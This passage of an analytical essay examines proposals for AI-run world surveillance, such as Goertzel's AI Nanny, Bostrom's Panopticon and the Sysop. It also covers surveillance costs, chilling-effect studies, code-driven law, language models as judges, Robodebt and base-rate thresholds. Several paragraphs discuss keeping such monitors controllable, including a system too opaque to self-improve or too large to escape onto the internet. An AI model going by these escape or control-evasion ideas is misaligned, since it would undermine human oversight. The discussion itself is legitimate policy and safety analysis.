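| AI Nanny | Activity online and in the physical world | Block threatening technologies, run robots, relieve disease and scarcity | As far above humans as humans are above apes | Nobody | Within 200 years, with a possible relaunch |
| Narrow AI police | AI research, biological and nuclear threats | Identify dangerous people and projects so that the state can stop them | Narrow | The state that took over the world | No date |
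| Upload | Activity on most computers | Direct worldwide surveillance and stop dangerous projects | Human, but faster | Whoever runs the software around it | No date |
| High-tech Panopticon | What each tag wearer does and says | Flag suspicious activity for officers to handle | Narrow | Human officers and their supervisors | No date |
| Sysop | Potentially all matter and computation | Block aggression and abuse | Far above human | Nobody | No date |

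A monitor has to be capable enough to recognise what it is looking for. When critics asked how the Nanny would notice someone building an AI smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Narrow AI police would not have that advantage over the researchers they watched. Turchin acknowledges that a world government that did without more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that used it would face the control problem again.

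Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The next two are a large system that relies more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning, and a network of narrow AI police. The fourth is Goertzel's version, which they agree would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had already objected that a safe Nanny would need most of the alignment problem solved. Turchin and his colleagues hope that a weaker system could offer a "Goldilocks' path", able to control research while people can still control it. They suggest building it from opaque neural networks, so that it could not easily improve itself, and making it too large to escape onto the internet.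 The opacity would also make it harder for overseers to check.

Whether such a path exists probably depends on the danger. Recognising someone assembling a known weapon takes much less intelligence than recognising the beginnings of a new kind of superintelligence. A controllable monitor might therefore work against home-made bombs but fail against AI research, which is what Turchin most wants to police.

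### Later views

Turchin and colleagues warn that plans to take over the world with the first powerful AI would give states a reason to militarise it. They suggest that teams of humans and AI, or a collection of specialised AI services, might be safer and more ethical.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a friendly AI should aim for. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. Unlike the original Sysop, this version is temporary, although it would presumably decide for itself when to vanish. Yudkowsky called this scenario only a human guess, which he could not program into a friendly AI.

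Goertzel has changed his position the most. By 2023 he preferred general AI to be introduced in a decentralised way, like the internet or Linux, according to TWIML AI's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023). In Shapira's 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he says he would speed up AI research if everyone's work accelerated equally, partly because he expects his own group to finish first. He sees no prospect of a benevolent world government managing AI in the next few years. He also argues against permanently fixing one society's current values in a very powerful system, and doubts anyone could do it.

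Goertzel may never have retracted his AI Nanny proposal outright, though even in 2011 he wrote that the idea irritated him and that he wanted the Singularity at once. But his current views weaken the case for it. He now thinks the greatest danger lies between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when people will try to use machines only slightly smarter than themselves for their own ends, and the Nanny was supposed to hold the world near that stage for up to 200 years.

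## Watching everyone: feasibility, cost and effects

Most of these designs assume that a machine can observe billions of people closely enough to notice the few who are planning something forbidden. Governments and companies already collect much of the necessary information. They used to have too few people to examine it, but AI can now do most of that work.

### Joining records into a profile

Most records reveal little on their own. A roadside camera stores a number plate, a time and a place, and a shop stores a purchase. Investigators can join two records if both contain the same identifier, such as a name, phone number or address. A number plate leads to the vehicle's registered owner, and the owner's address leads to tax and health records. These may contain identifiers that lead to more records.

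Records can be linked to a person even when they don't include a name. Phones carry an advertising code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. If a phone is usually at one address overnight and at another during working hours, it probably belongs to the person who lives at the first and works at the second.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) works this way. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media published a leaked May 2024 inventory of the agency's tools. According to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*, an investigator can start with a name, face, phone number or location and move on to immigration files, travel records, financial reports, social media and vehicle-tracking systems. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, adds that the Department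 of Homeland Security has paid Palantir more than $113 million to build profiles of individuals. The profiles draw on tax and Medicaid records that the government used to keep separate to protect privacy. One Palantir app gives ICE agents a person's likely address with a "confidence score".

Mistakes spread through the same links. In April 2024 a networked number-plate reader made by Flock Safety misread the plate of Brandon Upchurch's truck in Toledo, Ohio, and flagged the truck as stolen. *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026) recounts that police received the alert within minutes, set a dog on him and arrested him. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but he lost his job and his home.

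American courts have limited some kinds of tracking. Police need a warrant to follow someone's phone location for an extended period, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court restricted geofencing, which identifies the phones present in a chosen area. But agencies can buy location data from companies. ICE bought access to a tool that covers hundreds of millions of phones and can follow them from a neighbourhood to their owners' homes. Cox (2026), in *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods*, reports that an internal ICE legal analysis found that searching the tool's data requires no warrant. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, calls such purchases an "end-run around the law". In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban them, but it failed in the Senate.

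### What machine reading changed

Databases could match identifiers long before modern AI, but understanding the content of messages and video was much harder. A keyword search can find the word "bomb", but it can't tell a threat from a film review. Language models can summarise and translate a conversation and judge what the speakers probably mean. Vision models can describe what people in a video are doing.

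In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting communications data on an enormous scale. Ball (2026), a journalist who reported on those documents, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the NSA could not analyse so much data in real time. When Congress asked for successes, the only one the agency could show involved an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball argues that AI has removed the limit on analysis, and Epstein (2026) agrees in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*.

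Both writers campaign against surveillance, but simple arithmetic supports them on this point. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of roughly three-quarters of a word. Suppose a person sends and receives 10,000 words a day and a model costs 10 cents per million tokens, about the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025. Reading everything once would cost about 50 cents per person per year, or roughly $170 million for the whole US population. For comparison, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) awarded $513 million to 11 surveillance companies in 2026, according to The Guardian's *Report sheds light on ICE’s booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools*.

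Getting access to what people write is now a bigger obstacle than reading it. End-to-end encryption keeps messages from everyone except the sender and the recipient, unless someone breaks into one of their phones. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that ICE uses software from the company Paragon to do this remotely. Companies can already read other text, including conversations with chatbots, which some AI companies scan for signs of danger.

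### The cost of watching everyone

The High-tech Panopticon would need video and sound as well as text. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. He does not estimate the actual cost.

The calculation depends on the measure of GDP. Nominal GDP converts each country's output at market exchange rates, while purchasing-power GDP adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives a higher world total. The table uses rounded figures, with a world population of 7.7 billion in 2019 and 8.3 billion in 2026.

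| Year and measure | World GDP | Cost at $140 per person | What 1% of GDP would buy per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, nominal | $88 trillion | 1.2% | $114 |
| 2019, purchasing power | $140 trillion | 0.8% | $182 |
| 2026, nominal | $125 trillion | 0.9% | $151 |
| 2026, purchasing power | $220 trillion | 0.5% | $265 |

When Bostrom published the figure, it was correct only for purchasing-power GDP. It is now correct for nominal GDP too, partly because of inflation. Nominal GDP is probably the better measure, because countries buy chips and cameras at world prices, though purchasing power matters more for the wages of the officers who review suspicious footage. In the poorest countries, where GDP per person is only a few hundred dollars, $140 would be a large share of it. Richer countries would have to pay for much of the system there, because Bostrom's argument requires every state to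 take part.

Google says its Gemini models use roughly 300 tokens for each second of video with sound, so a year of continuous footage would come to about 9.5 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, having AI watch it would cost around $950 per person, or $7.9 trillion for the whole world, which is 6% of nominal GDP. For AI to do the watching for $140 per person, the price would have to fall to about 1.5 cents per million tokens, and that would leave nothing for devices, data transmission, storage or staff. AI prices have been falling fast enough that this could plausibly happen within a year or two of 2025.

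A cheaper design would use a small program on each device to discard uneventful footage. If it passed on only 5%, running the larger model would cost about $47 per person, or 0.3% of world GDP. But the larger model would never check the discarded footage, which matters if the system must miss no more than one attack in hundreds of thousands.

Human review would take fewer people than one might expect. If the software flagged each person once a month and an officer spent five minutes on each case, review would take one hour per person per year, which about 5 million full-time officers could handle. More frequent false alarms would raise the number of officers in proportion.

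Cost alone no longer looks like a lasting barrier. Bostrom suggests that the system might even save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons, though this assumes that it would work as intended.

### What governments use in 2026

Nobody has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but partial systems already cover large populations. Flock's network, among the largest in the United States, has more than 100,000 cameras according to *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (Popa, 2026), or nearly 80,000 according to Gibbons-Shapiro. Shahid reports that it scans 20 billion vehicles a month. With roughly 290 million registered vehicles, this would average about 70 scans per vehicle per month, although cameras are much denser in some places.

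Police use the network to find stolen cars and suspects, but some officers have used it for personal reasons. By August 2026 *The Washington Post* had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches, many involving men spying on wives, girlfriends or former partners (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). In San Jose, California, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The police force fired him, but he faced no criminal charge, partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches do not cover number-plate data.

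Federal agencies have also used local cameras. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that police searched Flock's database for immigration purposes even in states that forbid local officers to enforce immigration law. The Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had illegally given CBP access to the state's data, and ordered the company to stop. CBP has also tracked phones with location data from the online advertising industry, according to an internal document described in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026).

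Other capabilities are at an earlier stage. The campaign group S.T.O.P. (2026), citing *WIRED*, says that some police forces are testing a new Flock platform that identifies drivers' associates and combines their movements with case files and commercial identity records. The ACLU objects to a feature that analyses driving patterns for signs of crime. This software can flag drivers as suspects, whereas police would once have had a suspect before they searched for a car.

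Much less is publicly known about intelligence agencies. In September 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that American agencies acquire. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that federal police agencies should have to disclose their purchases too. In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to process huge quantities of data, and that the AI can probably map relationships and predict movements. Privacy International inferred much of this from leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks, so its account is weaker evidence than the records of police misuse.

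Ball describes a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI-run accounts to infiltrate protest groups, identify their members and prepare mass arrests. He argues that all the technology for this already exists. No public evidence shows that any American agency has combined it in this way.

### How people behave when watched

Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 created a natural experiment, because many people suddenly learned that the NSA might be recording what they did online. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising and stood at about 3 million a month just before the disclosures. Within two months they had fallen by more than a quarter, to about 2.2 million, and they had not fully recovered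 a year later.

This pattern suggests that lawful readers avoided subjects that might make them look suspicious. But Penney could not observe individual readers or ask why they stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. They collected data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. After June 2013, searches fell for terms rated as likely to cause trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. Since the disclosures were about the government, the second result suggests that fear of surveillance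 can spread to matters unrelated to security.

Neither study shows how long such effects would last under permanent monitoring. Ball notes that cameras are everywhere in London and life there continues largely unchanged, but he attributes this to almost nobody watching the recordings. People may therefore have become used to cameras but not to being watched.

Evidence from East Germany covers a much longer period. By the late 1980s, roughly one East German in a hundred was informing for the Stasi, whose district offices recruited informers at different rates. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares neighbouring areas on either side of district borders. These areas were otherwise similar, so differences between them after reunification could show the effects of heavier spying.

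A study of Stasi informers found that people in areas with more of them later trusted strangers and institutions less. Years after the Stasi had gone, these areas also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. The study compared areas across borders, which makes it stronger evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation. But the informers were often colleagues, neighbours or friends, and the state used their reports to ruin careers and imprison people. An automated system might do less damage to trust between individuals, since nobody would need to suspect a friend of informing. It could still damage trust in institutions, and it would watch far more people than the Stasi could.

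### Narrower forms of monitoring

Some writers think a monitor could find dangerous people without exposing everyone else. In a 2018 talk, the researcher Garfinkel compared such a monitor to a dog that sniffs bags for explosives. An officer who opens every bag sees everything inside, but an officer with a perfectly accurate dog opens only the bags that contain explosives and learns nothing about the rest. The owner can also tell whether the dog barked. Real detectors make mistakes, so some innocent people would still have their bags searched.

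Cryptography can do something similar with records. Suppose someone robs three banks and the police want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of records and look for numbers that appeared three times. Instead, each record-holder can scramble its list with its own secret key and pass it to the others, who scramble it again with theirs. If the order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, a number on all three lists ends up as the same code on each. The record-holders then unscramble only the matching codes, and the police receive perhaps one or two numbers. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper that showed how to do such a search.

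A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agency could use one to prove that it was following a search rule approved by the public, even if the rule had to stay secret. The proof would not rule out the agency having another copy of the data.

Governments can also monitor dangerous materials instead of people. Nielsen discusses synthetic DNA, which companies make to order and which someone could use to build a pathogen. Members of one industry consortium do about 80% of this DNA synthesis. They compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens, check their customers, and refuse suspicious requests. They also keep records of every order for at least eight years, and are not currently required to encrypt them.

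Nielsen describes three proposed improvements, some of which a project called SecureDNA has built into a prototype. Companies could encrypt each sequence before sending it for screening, so that the screening service never learned what the customer ordered. They could keep the list of dangerous sequences secret, because it would be useful to attackers. And they could store encrypted orders after making the DNA. If a new pathogen later appeared, an independent authority could release a key to reveal who ordered it, much as a judge issues a search warrant.

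Like any control on materials, this works only when the danger depends on something scarce. The people who design the search must also know what they are looking for. Nielsen says that current DNA screening is easy to evade. Nielsen also gives the example of a nineteenth-century officer visiting the Manhattan Project, who would see a huge secret operation to separate uranium but have no idea what it was for. A system that had to recognise entirely new dangers would need to examine much more of what people did, which would remove most of the privacy that a narrow search preserves.

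Trust is another difficulty. Keeping a list of forbidden sequences or search terms secret hides it from attackers, but also prevents the public from noticing if officials add something unrelated to mass destruction. Officials can misuse their keys, and attackers can steal them. Nielsen points out that the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, on Bruce Ivins, a US army biodefence researcher who had helped investigate the attacks. Even if a system worked as promised, few people could check the mathematics themselves, and those who doubted the promise might still avoid sensitive subjects, as Wikipedia's readers seem to have done in 2013.

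Independent auditors could check the system on the public's behalf. *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, from interface, recommends that oversight bodies regularly review agencies' logs and demand more detailed information when they need it. Missouri now requires police to audit their searches of number-plate databases every month. But an audit covers only the searches that a system records, and someone must be able to act on the results.

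Deleting data is cruder than encrypting it, but easier to understand. Missouri requires police to delete number-plate records after 30 days unless they are part of an active investigation. A Wyoming bill would require deletion within three minutes for plates with no connection to an investigation or offence. Deletion prevents later misuse of the records, but also stops investigators from using them to trace an attacker.

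In *Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel writes that cryptography could make more private forms of surveillance possible, but he thinks it is too early to predict a transformation. Nielsen calls beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort" and fears that under existing forms of government it could be as bad as the dangers it was meant to prevent.

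## Turning norms into machine decisions

After recording what someone did, a monitor has to decide whether the act broke a norm. Legislatures write laws for people, who use common sense to fill the gaps and go to court when that fails. A machine can decide millions of cases before any court considers one, so whoever builds it must first settle questions the legislature left open.

### Rules and standards

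Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a 30 mph speed limit, fixes in advance what counts as a breach. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case. Rules are predictable, but they prohibit some harmless acts and permit some dangerous ones. A driver who does 32 mph on an empty road at dawn breaks the limit, while one who does 29 mph past a crowded school in fog does not. Under a standard, a judge can treat both drivers sensibly, but drivers cannot be sure beforehand what the standard requires, and two judges may apply it differently.

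Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code. Standards are harder to translate, partly because they are deliberately vague. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" leave room for context and changing social norms. A programmer who replaces "reasonable care" with a minimum two-second gap between cars has turned the standard into a rule, with a rule's faults. Training a model on past court decisions would keep more of the flexibility, but the developer would have to choose which courts and decades to use.

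Even a clear rule can change when a machine applies it. Baseball's rulebook defines the top and bottom of the strike zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees. Major League Baseball's automated system sets them at 53.5% and 27% of the batter's height, and checks the ball only as it crosses the middle of the plate. *Inside Baseball* treats this gap between the written and enforced rules as deliberate.

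*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) discusses the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that law written as code merges enacting a law, interpreting it and applying it into one step. Normally a parliament sets a speed limit, the police decide how to apply it, and a court can reject their interpretation. If a program applies the limit directly, the programmer's interpretation takes effect in every case at once.

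*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the choices involved in making an AI system follow the law. Developers must decide which country's law applies, which areas of law to include, whether to interpret a text by its wording or its purpose, and how certain compliance has to be.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and matched it to the speed limits along the route. They then asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs to find the violations and issue mock tickets.

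Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it in person.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that students' programs, all using the same data, issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

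One reason was that a sensor takes readings continuously. Suppose it records a car's speed once a second, and the driver spends ten minutes at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. If the program counts every reading as an offence, it issues 600 tickets. If it counts an unbroken run of readings as a single offence, it issues one ticket, and if it allows a 5 mph margin, it issues none. Legislatures did not have to choose between these methods when officers took only a few readings with a speed gun. The car in the experiment also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit, which is a practical argument for some margin.

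The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

The students had no legal training, and a transport ministry could have narrowed the range of results by specifying the margin and what counted as a single offence. Those choices could matter more to drivers than a small change in the limit itself. The researchers warned against leaving them to outside contractors, and recommended that people with rule-making authority make them and that the code be open to inspection. Precise drafting would help, but it would not catch every problem. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) finds numerical provisions in European traffic regulations with undesirable mathematical consequences, some of which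 lawmakers could have missed even if they had written the provisions as code.

### Language models as judges

Language models can apply a standard without anyone first converting it into numbers. Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson tested this in a 2024 study by showing GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet hundreds of clips from Amazon's Ring home-security cameras and asking whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models almost always answered that there was no crime or that they could not tell, although 39% of the clips showed one. Yet they recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the clips.

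The models often disagreed with one another about the same clip. Some were also less likely to recommend calling the police in mostly white neighbourhoods, even though the researchers had told them nothing about who lived there. The study calls this "norm inconsistency": a model applies different norms to similar situations. All three models are now several generations behind the best ones of 2026. Experiments on legal judgement give a better idea of how newer models behave, though they use written cases instead of video.

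In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, and in whether a previous ruling supported upholding or reversing his conviction. GPT-4o largely followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done, while the judges did the opposite. When the earlier ruling supported upholding the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, compared with only about 40% of the judges. However, the groups of judges were very small, and a judge could argue that remorse was legally relevant.

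In a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested rules against standards. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car crash, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Judges in Wyoming had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. Judges in South Dakota had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

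By these criteria, GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and 61 federal judges followed it 52% of the time. The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured person without full compensation. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but weaker models made errors. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was correct in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one.

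A perfect score under the standard is harder to interpret. Posner and Saran doubt that the case has only one right answer under South Dakota law, since the materials permit exceptions and one judge gave a reasoned argument for the other state. If they are right, some of the judges' errors were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5 scored 100% partly because it gave the answer the experiment's designers preferred.

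Jonathan Choi has criticised the use of general-purpose models as judges. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), he used Claude 3.5 to rephrase each of five contract scenarios 2,000 times and found that models' answers were sensitive to the wording. He also found that different models often disagreed, and objected that running one model repeatedly does not produce a sample of independent judges. *Prompting from the bench* reached similar conclusions from 138 insurance scenarios, and argued that judges should hesitate to trust a system that was wrong a fifth of the time, even if its answers were stable.

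Posner and Saran accept the point about sampling and say they were measuring one model's average response. To check for sensitivity to wording, they told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly, and it still followed the law every time. This is some evidence that newer models are more stable, but they tested far fewer variations than Choi did.

Other negative results also come from older models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several of them on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with an American appeals court in four of eight cases about whether a legal text was ambiguous. Human judges also disagree about this because they have no agreed threshold for ambiguity, so disagreeing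 with one court is not necessarily a mistake.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a precise rule without the information it required. Unemployment benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2016, the government's automated system compared the earnings recipients had reported with annual totals from the tax office. When the figures did not match and the recipient could not explain the difference, the system divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

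This gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits. Suppose a single casual worker gets no shifts for 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income and receives about A$530 a fortnight in benefits. She then works full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, so she owes the government nothing.

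Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the system assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. In 2016–17 the first A$104 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. It then fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income up to A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that:

- 0.50 × (254 − 104) = A$75.00
- 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = A$447.60
- total reduction = A$522.60 a fortnight

Over the 13 fortnights she received benefits, the false debt comes to 13 × A$522.60, or about A$6,794, which is nearly everything she was paid.

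Before Robodebt, officials investigated mismatches and usually obtained evidence from employers. The new system left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. Those who did not reply could receive a debt based on averaging alone, and the government could take repayments from their benefits or tax refunds. Removing most of the investigation allowed the department to go from about 20,000 interventions a year to about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016.

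When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The commission found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet the next year still indicated that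 no new legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and kept using averaging in other cases. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

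### The human alternative

A fair assessment of automated judgement must also consider how people enforce norms. In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021) studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers often did drivers a favour by recording a speed just below the threshold for a higher fine, but they did this less often for minority drivers than for white drivers. Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of the officers discriminated. A program with no access to a driver's race would not discriminate directly, but it might still treat groups differently because of where the cameras were.

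Machines are also easier to test for bias. An auditor can give a model the same case hundreds of times, changing only the suspect's name. A human judge would remember the case and probably guess the purpose of the test. If the auditor finds a fault, engineers can correct every copy of the model, whereas retraining thousands of officers takes years and may not work.

But an audit finds only the differences that someone thinks to look for. Researchers found the pattern in the home-security study by comparing the models' recommendations with information about each neighbourhood. Even an obvious fault can go uncorrected. Robodebt's formula was simple enough to check with a calculator, but the government still used it for years.

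One advantage of human inconsistency is that an officer's mistake affects only that officer's cases. If every camera or welfare office uses the same model, its mistakes affect everyone in the same situation. The case for machines is therefore strongest where officials can define the right answer, test for it and correct the system quickly.

### What stronger models can and cannot settle

Better models will probably avoid many of the errors described above. Current models already read legal materials more accurately and apply them more consistently than the models of 2024 did. GPT-4's contradictory answers about a doorbell video should therefore not be the main reason to reject automated judgement.

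A stronger model could also detect when it lacked the facts. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the model could request bank records before claiming a debt. This would have prevented many false debts if the government had let the model stop the process. But the government's own lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, so a model that could only advise might have made no difference.

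Greater intelligence helps less when people disagree about the norm itself. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a driver could slow from 30 mph to 20 mph for half a mile, which would take 30 seconds longer and reduce the chance of killing someone by one in 20 million. If an hour is worth £15, the delay costs 12.5 pence. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is 10 pence and reasonable care does not require the driver to slow down. At £3 million, the benefit is 15 pence and reasonable care requires slowing down.

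A superintelligence might estimate the probability far better than any court. It could also predict how most people would value the life or the time, but someone would still have to decide which population to ask and whether the majority's view should prevail. People who agree on every fact can disagree about these questions. Today, courts in different places can give different answers and revise them as opinions change, whereas a single monitor would apply one valuation to every driver.

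## Setting the threshold for intervention

Even a monitor that understood every norm perfectly would often be unsure whether a particular person was about to break one. Someone therefore has to set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before the system acts. A low threshold produces many false positives, which are innocent people or acts flagged as breaches, but raising it lets more guilty people through. The trade-off is worst for very rare crimes, because almost everyone the system examines is innocent.

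### Base rates

The base rate is the share of people who are actually planning the forbidden act. Bostrom's guess about the size of the undeterrable apocalyptic residual gives a base rate of one in a million, or 8,000 people in 8 billion. Suppose that all 8,000 are plotting and a monitor screens the whole world once. It flags 99% of the plotters and only 0.1% of innocent people:

- plotters flagged: 0.99 × 8,000 = 7,920
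- plotters missed: 8,000 − 7,920 = 80
- innocent people flagged: 0.001 × 7,999,992,000 = about 8 million

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of the people it screens, but fewer than one in 1,000 of those it flags is a plotter, because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one. A flag is still strong evidence, since a plotter is 990 times as likely as an innocent person to trigger one (99% divided by 0.1%).

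Bostrom expects that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home and a few great cities had already been destroyed, people would strongly support jailing a hundred innocents for every genuine plotter to prevent another attack. He is predicting public opinion, not making a recommendation. With 7,920 plotters caught, that ratio would allow 792,000 wrongful detentions. Staying within that limit would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example.

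| False-positive rate | Innocents flagged in one screening | Innocents per plotter caught | False flags in a year of daily screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,010 | 2.9 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 101 | 292 million |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 | 2.9 million |

The monitor would have to screen people repeatedly, since a person who is harmless today may start plotting next month. If it screened everyone daily and its errors were independent, a 0.01% false-positive rate would flag about 287 million innocent people at least once a year. To keep the yearly total near 792,000, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 3.7 million each day. Real errors would not be independent, because a crime novelist or an explosives engineer might trigger the system every week. The system would therefore flag fewer innocent people but flag them more often. Repeated screening would also catch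 some plotters whom the monitor missed the first time, though probably not those who had learned how to look innocent.

Demanding stronger evidence would reduce the false flags, but more than 80 plotters would then get through, and a single one might be enough to end civilisation. The threshold would therefore have to be lower, even though false positives were already overwhelming.

### Different thresholds for different actions

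The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. If each flag led only to a five-minute review by an officer, reviewing all 8 million would take about 370 full-time staff a year. If they cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 95% of the plotters, about 80,000 innocent people and 7,524 plotters would remain, a ratio of about 11 to one. However, the officers would have released 396 plotters whom the machine had caught. They would also need information that the machine had lacked or misread, or they would tend to repeat its mistakes.

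Detention needs much better evidence than a review does, but it is hard to say how much better. Bostrom mentions a policy of jailing people when unreliable indicators suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. If the estimates were accurate, the policy would jail at most 99 innocent people for each plotter, on average. A milder version he describes would only bar these people from the equipment and materials needed for such an attack.

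Comparing expected harms does not by itself produce a sensible threshold. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, detaining the plotter would certainly prevent it, and wrongly imprisoning someone for life is as bad as one death. Detaining anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being a plotter would then do more good than harm. A person chosen at random already has roughly that chance, so the calculation comes close to justifying the imprisonment of everyone.

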